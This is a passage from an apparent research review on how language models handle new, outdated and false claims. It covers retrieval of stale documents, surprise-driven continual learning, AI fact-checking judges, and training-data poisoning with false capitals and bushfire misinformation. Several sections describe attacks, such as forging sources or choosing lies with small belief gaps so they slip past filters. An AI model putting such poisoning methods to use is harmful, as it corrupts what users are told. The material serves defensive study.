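The audit offers some evidence of progress. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The share with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on this second measure. The comparison is rough because the BBC used some paid versions in the first round and only free ones in the second.

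Search had also made chatbots less likely to say that they could not answer. In the broadcasters' audit, they declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU and BBC also cite the monitoring company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions on false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard blamed this change for a rise in false answers. A chatbot without search can decline because it has no information, but one that has found a page can always produce an answer, even if the page is poor.

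All the models in these tests are now old. The newest in FutureBench is GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, the end of the last month the benchmark covers. Newer models can probably answer many of its "newer" questions from memory and would then resist false passages about them better, but that would not show that they handle news better. Lai and Huang designed the benchmark so that researchers can add later events, and only questions about those events would test a current model on claims it could not have learned.

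Better models may not do better on such claims. GPT-5.1 answered more of the older questions from memory than o4-mini did, but under the ordinary prompt it accepted more false passages about newer events.

Live search could change the results more than a later cutoff would, because it lets a model look for other accounts, which none of these experiments allowed. A model that read a false report of a minister's resignation could check the ministry's website, or notice that no other outlet had the story. Searching would help most with prominent events and least with obscure ones, as Germain's hot dog ranking showed. For it to help, the additional pages would also have to be independent of one another.

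Search also leaves the choice of sources to the system. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots use content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This shows that real source names, which the experiments omitted, are not enough to keep unreliable outlets out of a chatbot's answers. Because a chatbot can quote an outlet without endorsing it, the finding does not show how often users received false claims.

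## Can AI models tell when older evidence has stopped applying?

Some documents mislead a model even though they were accurate when written. Before 2024, a legal guide could correctly state that American courts defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court then ended this forty-year-old rule, known as the *Chevron* doctrine, so that statement is now wrong in existing copies of the guide.

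Caution about new claims makes this problem worse. When the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, forty years of court decisions supported the doctrine, and the only evidence that it had ended was a few minutes of news coverage. A system that requires a long record before it changes an answer will keep giving outdated answers.

### Outdated documents against correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of this kind: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Official sources with dates support both the old answer and the current one. In one medical case, experts withdrew or narrowed the advice to routinely give beta-blockers to heart attack survivors whose hearts still pump well.

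The researchers asked each model a question first alone, then with one outdated document. They counted a failure only if the model answered correctly without the document but not with it. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% when the document was labelled only with its year. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, they lost 66% and 75%.

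A model that gave the old answer under that instruction was partly following the instruction, so the lower figures measure its judgement more fairly. But the higher figures matter to developers, who may write such an instruction to make a chatbot use its search results. Lai and Huang's prompts had a similar effect with false passages.

The table shows the share of correct answers that four models lost when they received the instruction.

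| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models did worse in medicine and better in software, so size alone does not protect a model from being misled by outdated evidence. Knowing the correct answer does not either. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It also lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

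Switching off retrieval would not solve the problem. When six Qwen and Llama models received the current medical document instead, none of their correct answers became wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 35 of its 36 wrong answers. The models mostly followed whichever document they received. Each document was one line containing a year and a recommendation. A real guideline would contain more clues about its age but might look more authoritative.

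Ahmed and colleagues also asked the two small models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama called all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. Qwen called 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. When instructed in separate prompts to follow the document, both models still failed on about two thirds or more of the questions whose documents they had doubted. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B recognised that birthplaces don't change but accepted a new one anyway.

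### Dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates help, using 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. They kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. For example, if a 2018 recommendation held until 2024, a model should follow it when answering as of 2022 but not as of 2025. In two other versions, the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, in a sentence in one and a small table in the other.

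The next table shows how much more often each model gave the old answer while it was valid than afterwards, in percentage points. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

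Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about validity but do not reliably infer it from ordinary dates. I agree, but the inference is often impossible from those dates alone. Someone who knows that a recommendation dates from 2018 and that it is now 2025 cannot tell whether it changed in 2024 without remembering the change or looking it up. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers traced this comparison inside the two large models and found that some of the components involved also help compare ordinary dates and check numbers against a threshold.

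Models seldom identify correctly when a recommendation changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test from 721 differences between older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they asked whether the old and new recommendations were correct as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right time in only 3.64% of cases and varied irregularly in 78%. The test is strict, because a few stray answers among the 54 for each case could break the pattern. But in another 13% of cases, GPT-5 endorsed the new recommendation for every year, including years before it was issued.

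One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on older guidelines from 38% to 52% and on current ones from 80% to 85%, but another lowered its accuracy on current guidelines by three percentage points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also received web pages that may have contradicted it.

### Ranking newer documents first

A search system could try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple way to do this, using one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their program took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scored each one:

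score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. In a collection spanning 2004 to 2024, a document from 2014 would score 0.25 less than an equally relevant one from 2024.

With accurate dates, this ranking reduced the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine. Qwen's failure rate on law fell the most, from 64% to 54%. The improvement was modest, since more than half of the correct answers still became wrong in all four tests. Without dates, the effect ranged from an improvement of four points to a worsening of about one. With incorrect dates, the program never selected the current document, which made it worse than a search that ignored dates.

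Wrong dates are a practical concern because website owners can change a page's date without changing anything else. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) suggests that a newer date could make models rank a page higher. Researchers added invented dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven favoured the passages with newer dates. The average date in the top half of the list moved forward by about four months for the most resistant model and by more than a year for the least resistant. This preference for newer text does not show that models can work out whether its content still applies.

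### Older facts inside the weights

A model can also give an outdated answer without reading any document, because its training text contains both the old fact and the new one. *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. One question was how many of Amazon's cloud regions support a particular search service. For every question, the correct answer was the latest one published before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could have learned it.

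The 12 models answered 12% to 51% of the questions correctly in their own words, and 53% to 76% when they could choose from four options. Between 23% and 54% of the answers in their own words were outdated, meaning they had once been right. For those questions, the same model picked the current answer from the options 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the subject. Nakshatri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had the newer fact but failed to recall it. Some of those choices must have been lucky, because random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, not far below 32%.

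Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured the preference more directly. They tested four small open models, without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, on 8,746 cases where one person replaced another in a post such as head of government or chief executive. They asked who holds the post, then asked again with a date on which the newer person held it. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names instead of reading its reply.

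The researchers counted a case as a conflict if the older name was more probable when the question omitted the date and the newer name was more probable when the question included it. To exclude facts that the model barely knew, they also required the newer name to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or part of a word) when the question included the date. This corresponds to a typical probability of at least e⁻³, or about 5%, per token.

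Conflicts made up between 4% and 10% of the cases that met this requirement. Without a date, every model preferred the older name in more than half of all cases. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the most conflicts, only about one in eight of those cases was a demonstrated conflict. In the rest, the model either preferred the older name even with the date, or its knowledge of the newer name was too weak to meet the requirement. Missing or weak knowledge therefore seems to explain most outdated answers about these posts.

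When Hossain and colleagues put a short date at the start of the question, the models switched to the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. The researchers had selected these conflicts because a date worked, so the result shows that the effect holds when the wording changes. It is little evidence of how often a date would fix outdated answers in general. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42% of the conflicts. In evolveQA, whose questions were not selected this way, stating the current date generally did not help.

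Both Hossain's and Guan's teams suggest that older facts have an advantage because they appear more often in training text. Suppose one person ran a company for ten years and a successor took over a year before the training cutoff. If people wrote about the company's chief executive at a steady rate, the training text would name the former one about ten times as often as the current one, so the correct answer would be the less familiar name.

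Some evidence fits this explanation. In Guan and colleagues' test, accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines. If models learned everything equally well up to the cutoff, accuracy would have dropped sharply there instead. In the three larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Those changes may have been old enough for the models to learn the new name but too recent for it to displace the old one. But neither team counted how often each fact appeared in the training text, and newer guidelines might be harder for other reasons. A better test would train otherwise identical models on text that mentions the old and new facts in different proportions.

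### When the documentation is newer than the model

When writing code, a model can follow older patterns from its training over a current document. Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and maintainers sometimes rename a function or change the information it needs. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 270 such changes from eight widely used Python libraries and asked 11 models, whose knowledge ended in 2023 or earlier, to write a short program using each changed or new function.

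With only a short note describing the change, the models tried to follow it 75% of the time, and the code ran in 43% of those attempts. Full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. The share of programs that both followed the update and ran rose from roughly 32% to 62%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of attempts that ran to about 74%.

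Even after this check, the models ignored the update completely in 195 programs. In 42% of these, they left out what the documentation required, and in another 16% they used only the old function. For example, GPT-4o mini had instructions for the new function `numpy.unique_values` but called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new name as a label for its result. That program would still work because the library keeps both functions. The models had the most trouble with changes to an existing function, perhaps because the familiar name prompted them to use it the old way.

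Nearly half of the programs that tried to follow the update but did not run had errors unrelated to it, so outdated knowledge did not cause every failure. The study also did not include unchanged functions for comparison. Outdated instructions are easier to notice in programming than in medicine, because they often produce an error message as soon as somebody runs the program, while a patient who receives outdated advice may not find out for years.

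Telling these models to trust the document would have helped them, but the same instruction greatly increased the failures with outdated medical advice. The right choice depends on whether the document or the model's memory is out of date, which the instruction doesn't indicate.

### Why neither the newest nor the most established claim always wins

Preferring the newest document fails when an older rule still applies to some people. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university that changes its graduation requirements but lets students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old ones. A model that prefers the most established claim instead will miss a recent rule change, and in some cases both approaches fail.

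| Question | Newest document | Most established claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do courts still follow *Chevron*, the day after the ruling? | Right | Wrong |
| Does a student who enrolled in 2020 have to meet the new graduation requirements? | Wrong | Right |
| Did the university allow pass/fail grading in autumn 2020, under a temporary pandemic rule? | Wrong | Wrong |

A document's date shows when it was written or published. The rule or fact it states has its own validity period, which can start later or end without notice, and it may apply only to some people. The mutability formula estimates how likely a fact is to have changed since the last check, but it cannot show whether it has.

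Dating a claim by when a system last read it works even worse. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested a memory program on 130 facts that had changed in software projects. After reading each old value and then the new one, the program supported correct answers 98.5% of the time. When it reread the old statements, as an assistant might when opening an old file, accuracy fell to 10.8% because it treated each repeated statement as a new change.

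A rule against restoring any discarded value raised accuracy to 97.7%, but it would fail whenever a project actually returned to an earlier setting. The program receives the old value, the new value and the old value again both when a project reverts and when a statement merely repeats an old document. Yadav points out that no rule using only this sequence can be right in both cases, however good the model is. The program also needs information that distinguishes them. Yadav's company develops memory software, and the rule was tested on the same cases that had revealed the problem, but the argument does not depend on the test.

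Nam and colleagues rank documents by validity periods as well as by similarity to the question. If a clause applies from a start date to an end date, and the question concerns time t, the main part of their measure is

distance = 0 if t falls within the period, and otherwise the time from t to the nearer end of the period

Under this measure, the temporary grading rule has a distance of zero for a question about autumn 2020, however many newer rules exist. The method improved a standard ranking score by up to 28.6%. One weakness is that a rule that expired yesterday has a distance of only one day, although it is no more valid than one that expired ten years ago. The test was also favourable to the method, because an AI model wrote the 12,000 questions and every date needed to answer them was available. In five earlier collections the researchers examined, between 4% and 96% of the necessary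 dates were available.

The missing date is usually the end date, because a rule's author seldom knows when it will be replaced. When the Supreme Court decided *Chevron* in 1984, it could not have known that the decision would be overruled in 2024. A system that retrieves an old ruling therefore has to look for a later document that overrules it. It also has to check who issued that document, because anyone can write that a page replaces all earlier guidance, and the ranking formula above would rank that page higher.

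## How can a model decide which new claims to learn?

A chatbot that repeats an overruled court decision from a web page can answer correctly the next day if it fetches a better page. But if a model trains on the first page, the mistake can enter its weights and affect every later answer on the subject. Developers who want a model to learn continually from what people tell it therefore have to decide which claims it may train on.

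### Surprise, stability and reward

Research on continual learning has mostly tried to prevent forgetting, because training on new material damages what a model learned earlier. One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new material. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, store the examples that surprise the model most, on the theory that it is most likely to forget those. The surprise of a text is the average negative log-probability of its tokens:

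s = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token, given the text before it)

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a 90% probability of coming next and "Lyon" a 0.1% probability. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.1 for "Paris" and 6.9 for "Lyon".

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, check each update for damage. They measure how much the update lowers the model's accuracy on earlier facts, lowers its confidence, or shifts its output probabilities. If the damage exceeds a limit, their program looks for the largest fraction of the update that stays within the limit, and rejects the update if that fraction is too small to be useful.

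*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model rewrites a passage as training material for itself and is rewarded for versions that help it answer questions about the passage from memory. This raised the model's accuracy on those questions from 33.5% to 47.0%.

None of these methods checks whether a claim is true. That is reasonable for tests on trusted datasets, but on the open web each method could favour a falsehood. A false claim about a familiar subject is surprising, so a method that selects surprising claims could choose it. SEAL would reward a model for memorising a false passage if the questions came from that passage. Hoy and Celik measure damage partly on facts from earlier updates, so if the model had learned a false claim first, their test would count correcting it as forgetting.

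### A stream of true and false claims

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested what such methods do when some of the claims are false. They invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport. They used 400 of the resulting 600 facts as true claims that no model could already know. They made lies, their term for false claims, from the other 200 by replacing the right value with a wrong one. A second kind of lie contradicted real facts that the model knew. These came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives.

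In most of the tests described here, 171 of the 571 claims (30%) were lies, split evenly between the two kinds. Some tests added 100 legitimate updates. To create these, the researchers took other real facts from CounterFact and treated each fact's false alternative as the new truth.

The learners were three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their original weights stayed fixed, and training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Claims arrived in batches of 16, and each appeared twice. The researchers counted a lie about a real fact as absorbed if the model afterwards gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. A lie about an invented person counted as absorbed if the false answer ranked first among all 12 to 18 options.

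### What learning by surprise picks up

The first check let the model train on a claim if its surprise was above 1, meaning the model gave the claim's tokens an average probability below about 37%. With no other check, the smallest model learned 80% of the true new facts, but it also learned 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of those about invented people.

A control system that trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims from each batch was only slightly safer than the surprise-driven system. About 255 of every 1,000 claims the control learned were lies, and the surprise-driven system's rate was almost the same, because both rates reflected the share of lies in the stream. But the control learned 88.9% of the lies about known facts, while the surprise-driven system learned 99.5%.

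The models also repeated these lies when answering freely, and the surprise-driven system did so in 98% of cases. But when the researchers reworded the questions, no system repeated more than 37% of the lies. "Absorbed" therefore means that a model favors the lie in the wording it was trained on, and it may not do so in every conversation.

The surprise-driven system is also a simplified version of SuRe. Hazard and colleagues train on all the incoming material and use surprise only to choose what to replay. The experiment suggests that SuRe would store and rehearse lies, but it does not show that SuRe would learn more of them than ordinary training would.

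Filtering by surprise could also remove the protection that true texts give against false ones. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained four models on texts about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of texts that gave a false version. When 10% were false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% this rose to 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The true texts evidently helped to preserve the old answers. A surprise filter would skip most of those true texts, because the model already predicts their content, and train on the false ones. Nobody has tested a surprise filter on such a mix, but even if only 10% of the texts about a fact were false, the texts the model trained on for that fact could be almost entirely false, at least at first.

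### Checking for damage afterwards

Metales and Grabenheinrich had meant their main safeguard to be a test for damage. After training on a batch, their program asks up to 200 questions about unrelated facts. For each question it calculates d, the drop in the model's preference for the true answer over a false one since before any learning. Harmless learning can also cause a drop, so the researchers first trained a model on true claims only. They took the average drop that only 5% of those batches exceeded (μ₀ = 0.446) as the limit for harmless learning, and treated a further drop of δ = 0.203 as harm. After n questions, the program calculates

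Λ = (δ / σ²) × (Σ d − n × (μ₀ + δ/2))

where σ² is the variance of d. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares harm with no harm. The program undoes the batch if Λ reaches 2.77, which means that the results are 16 times as probable if the batch was harmful. It keeps the batch if Λ falls to −1.56.

The test slowed learning without filtering out lies. The researchers combined it with a simulated judge that judged 70% of claims correctly. Lies made up 15.3% of the learned claims without the test and 14.7% with it, while the share of true new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%. A lie about one fact barely changes a model's answers about unrelated facts, so the test had little to detect. When a batch failed, the program threw out its true claims along with its lies. A simplified version of STABLE had the same problem and learned only 17% of the new facts.

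The researchers suggest that questions about closely related facts might reveal more, but such a test would probably detect any change, including improvements. In their experiments, systems that learned most of the legitimate updates kept 91–93% of the facts they had never trained on, compared with 97% for systems that learned few. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on false statements about capital cities, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 percentage points. Training on true statements about the same capitals lowered the score almost as much, a difference of only 0.31 points, so a damage test would have reacted to both.

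### Comparing a claim with what the model already knows

The next check asks whether a claim contradicts the model's own answer. The program has the original model complete the same sentence and calculates

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

It holds the claim back if the gap is 6 or more, meaning the model gives the claim's tokens, on average, at least about 400 times less probability than those of its own answer. It would hold back "Lyon" in the earlier example, which has a gap of 6.8. If a model gives a 2% probability to "nurse" as an invented person's profession and 10% to its own best guess, the gap is only 1.6, so the claim passes.

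The program has to run the check on the original model, without the adapter. In a pilot that used the updated model instead, the check held back 46% of the true claims because the model had become overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how well the gap separates two groups of claims with a statistic called AUC, for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The results depended heavily on which groups they compared:

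| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lies about known facts and true new facts | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Lies about invented people and true new facts | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Lies about known facts and legitimate updates | 0.53 |

For the smallest model, the check held back 76% of the lies about known facts, but also 27% of the true new facts. It could not detect lies about invented people, because the model had no beliefs about them to contradict. When lies were compared with updates, the check held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates, so being held back was almost no evidence that a claim was false.

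The last result follows almost entirely from the experiment's design. The lies and the updates were the same kind of sentence from the same dataset, and the researchers decided which ones counted as true, so no method that looked at the claim alone could have told them apart. Real news is a little easier to judge because a model can consider whether the fact in question can change, but some of the experiment's updates changed permanent facts, such as a person's mother tongue.

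A simpler signal, the original model's confidence in its own answer, worked about as well. Calculated without using the claim, it separated lies about known facts from new facts with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. The gap therefore mostly shows whether a claim concerns something the model already knows. Relying on the gap also protects the model's existing mistakes, because corrections contradict what the model believes, just as lies about known facts do.

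The check is still useful for sorting claims with little compute. It reduced the number of claims sent to a judge from about 661 to 374 per run, or by 43%. However, it does not protect against an attacker who can run the same model, try many lies and submit only those with a gap below 6. About 23% of the lies about known facts had a gap that small.

### AI models as judges

A model can identify a text as doubtful and still learn from it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated training documents on many subjects as very likely to be machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. For a model's judgement to affect what it learns, developers have to ask it to assess texts before training and act on its assessments.

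Metales and Grabenheinrich first simulated judges of varying accuracy. With a perfect judge, the model learned 86% of the new facts, kept 98% of the old ones and avoided nearly all the lies. With less accurate judges, it absorbed almost exactly the lies that the judge had wrongly approved. The judge therefore takes over the problem of deciding whether a claim is true, with no more evidence than the learner had.

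The researchers then gave the job to real AI models, prompting each one to act as a strict fact-checker, treat any trusted source it saw as correct, and answer "True" or "False". The table shows the share of claims that each of two models accepted.

| Kind of claim | phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
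| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges rejected every new fact that came without a source. A third judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaved similarly in a separate test, approving only about two of 170 false claims but rejecting about 198 of 390 true ones, nearly all of them unsourced. When an unsourced claim contradicted a known fact, approval did not indicate that the claim was true, since phi4 approved 4% of the true ones and 5.9% of the false ones.

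The prompt probably explains part of this strictness. It allowed only "True" or "False", so the judge could not mark an invented person's profession as unverifiable, and the instruction to be strict pushed it towards "False".

Giving a model more possible answers might help but would not solve the problem. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) let four AI judges choose between "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". On 150 claims that a benchmark labels as conflicting, they still gave a one-sided verdict 21% to 48% of the time, even though the prompt prohibited this and included three examples of the right label. In an earlier test, a panel of three models considered the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease.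 The panel answered "refuted" with 96% confidence.

With a separate prompt about the conflict, two of Xu's judges identified it in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Splitting the task into steps reduced the errors, but part of the reduction came from the judges labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. The exact rates are uncertain because nobody has independently confirmed the benchmark's "conflicting" labels.

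The rejection of sourced updates is harder to justify, because the prompt had said that the source was correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the same resistance when 13 models marked answers against an answer key. The researchers replaced the right answers in the key with wrong ones, and the models should still have followed the key. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. The model often marked answers wrong even when they matched the altered key.

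Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness affects judges in general, but GPT-5's accuracy on the same test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A newer judge might therefore accept many more sourced updates than phi4 did, though it would presumably accept updates with forged sources just as readily.

### Letting a trusted source overrule the model

Metales and Grabenheinrich added a rule that bypasses both the belief check and the judge. If the belief check holds back a claim but a trusted source gives the same value, the model learns the claim. The table shows the share of legitimate updates that the smallest model learned, with the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims in brackets. The simulated judge was right 90% of the time.

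| Checks | Simulated judge, sources for all claims | Simulated judge, sources for half | phi4, sources for half | Llama 3.2, sources for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 90% (42) | 90% (44) | 19% (23) | 23% (21) |
| Judge and belief check | 24% (33) | 24% (32) | 7% (16) | 8% (10) |
| Judge, belief check and source route | 98% (18) | 62% (24) | 47% (9) | 46% (5) |

With the simulated judge and sources for every claim, the route raised the share of updates learned from 24% to 98%. Most of that gain came from recovering updates the belief check had rejected, since the judge alone had let through 90%. With sources for half the claims, the full system learned 62% of updates, well below the judge alone. The route admitted nearly all the updates that had a source, but the judge and the belief check together let through only about a quarter of the rest.

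The columns for real judges are better evidence for the route, because the simulated judge was right about 90% of unsourced claims and no real judge came close to that. With phi4 or Llama 3.2 as the judge, adding the route and the belief check at least doubled the updates learned and more than halved the rate of lies, compared with the judge alone.

No lie entered through the route in these runs because the researchers had assumed that no lie would have a matching source. When they dropped that assumption and had an attacker forge sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the rate of lies rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000 learned claims. With forged sources for 30%, it reached 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone. If the rate rises steadily between 10% and 30%, adding the route stops reducing the rate of lies when about 14% of the lies about known facts have forged sources.

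Forging a source on the open web can take as little effort as Thomas Germain's hot dog article did. Relying on sources is therefore safest when the person making the claim cannot add to or change them, as with a government's official register. Genuine sources can also be out of date. When 30% of the sourced updates had a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

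None of the checks can establish that a new, unsourced claim is true if it concerns something the model has never encountered. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose learning such claims only after several independent confirmations. They borrow the criterion from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars call a report *mutawatir* if so many independent chains of narrators passed it on that they could hardly have agreed on a falsehood. Metales and Grabenheinrich have not tested the idea, and the model would need somewhere to store claims awaiting confirmation.

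### How a learned falsehood affects other answers

Training a model on a new claim can change its answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text included the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model's output described polluted water as often muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion".

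The researchers could predict this leakage from the probability the model gave a text's key word before training. Leakage was common when that probability was below 1 in 1,000 and rare when it was higher. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern. A system that selects surprising claims to learn would therefore select those most likely to leak.

Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce leakage. Rewriting the text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually lowered a measure of leakage by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the weights lowered it by 96% in PaLM 2. The models still memorised the texts, so these methods would limit the side effects of a false claim, but the model would still learn it.

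Changing some facts in a model causes more side effects than changing others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata, linking facts that mention the same person, place or thing. They taught four models false replacements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong up to five links from the changed fact.

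Errors appeared at every distance. Facts were more likely to become wrong if many other facts shared their answer, such as "Paris". False updates to these popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was clear in only one of the four models. Similar names explained few of the errors. Churina and colleagues likewise found that common, concrete facts were easier to overturn than specialised ones.

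The size of the effect is less certain. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B lost 93.9% of its correct answers to questions one link away from the false fact and 74.6% five links away. This small difference suggests that the training damaged the model's answers generally, as well as those connected to the false fact. In another test, the same model lost about 90% of its correct answers to questions that shared no people, places or things with the updates. Metales and Grabenheinrich's models kept at least 90% of unrelated facts in most of their tests, but their training included a penalty for drifting from the original model. They also counted a fact as kept if the model ranked the true answer above one false alternative, whereas Zhang and colleagues required the model to write the right answer.

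A similar penalty helped in the newer study. The researchers penalised the model when its answers to a small set of chosen questions moved away from its original answers. With questions about popular facts, the average loss in the five-link test fell from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% for random questions. Popular questions also gave the best results for both models on two public benchmarks. The penalty preserves whatever the model answered before, so developers would first have to check that those answers are right.

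### From a false fact to a wrong decision

Asking a model directly about a false claim does not show how it will use the claim. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game. The board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false capital from the model's training. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a group of four cities, then picks the city that best fits the answers. The program's rule never changes, so any change in its choices must come from the model's answers.

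Eight models were each trained on 1,000 false statements per country. When asked directly, they preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, however, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

But the game also revealed errors that direct questions would have missed. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and most of its additional mistakes were cities other than the false capital. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city. After training on fewer false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Even in those cases, 26 boards switched from the true capital to the false one, compared with about 3 between two models trained only on true statements.

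The same study used real misinformation from Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, less than 2% of the total, and then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires.

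Fifteen of the model's 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183. The other eight gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed them.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led models to repeat the false story. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to the false story in 58% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. When passages gave 183 instead but correctly described charges, none of the answers repeated the story. These results come from one set of claims and three training runs per condition. They resemble the results of the warehouse fire experiments, in which people kept a false explanation after learning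 that a detail was wrong, but the models had received no correction.

### Can later training remove a false claim?

Further training on other subjects does not seem to remove a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them for 2,048 more steps on geography texts that left out the countries involved. Afterward, 146 of 165 answers began with the false capital, up from 121.

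In one experiment, models that had first learned false capitals instead of the true ones were then trained on true statements. When asked directly, they preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time, but their accuracy in the game averaged 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game after the same training.

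The affected models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the correction, so in this case the correction damaged their decisions much more than the false statements had. The models could no longer answer the yes-or-no questions reliably, even when the question did not depend on which city they believed was the capital, and most of their new mistakes did not involve choosing the false capital.

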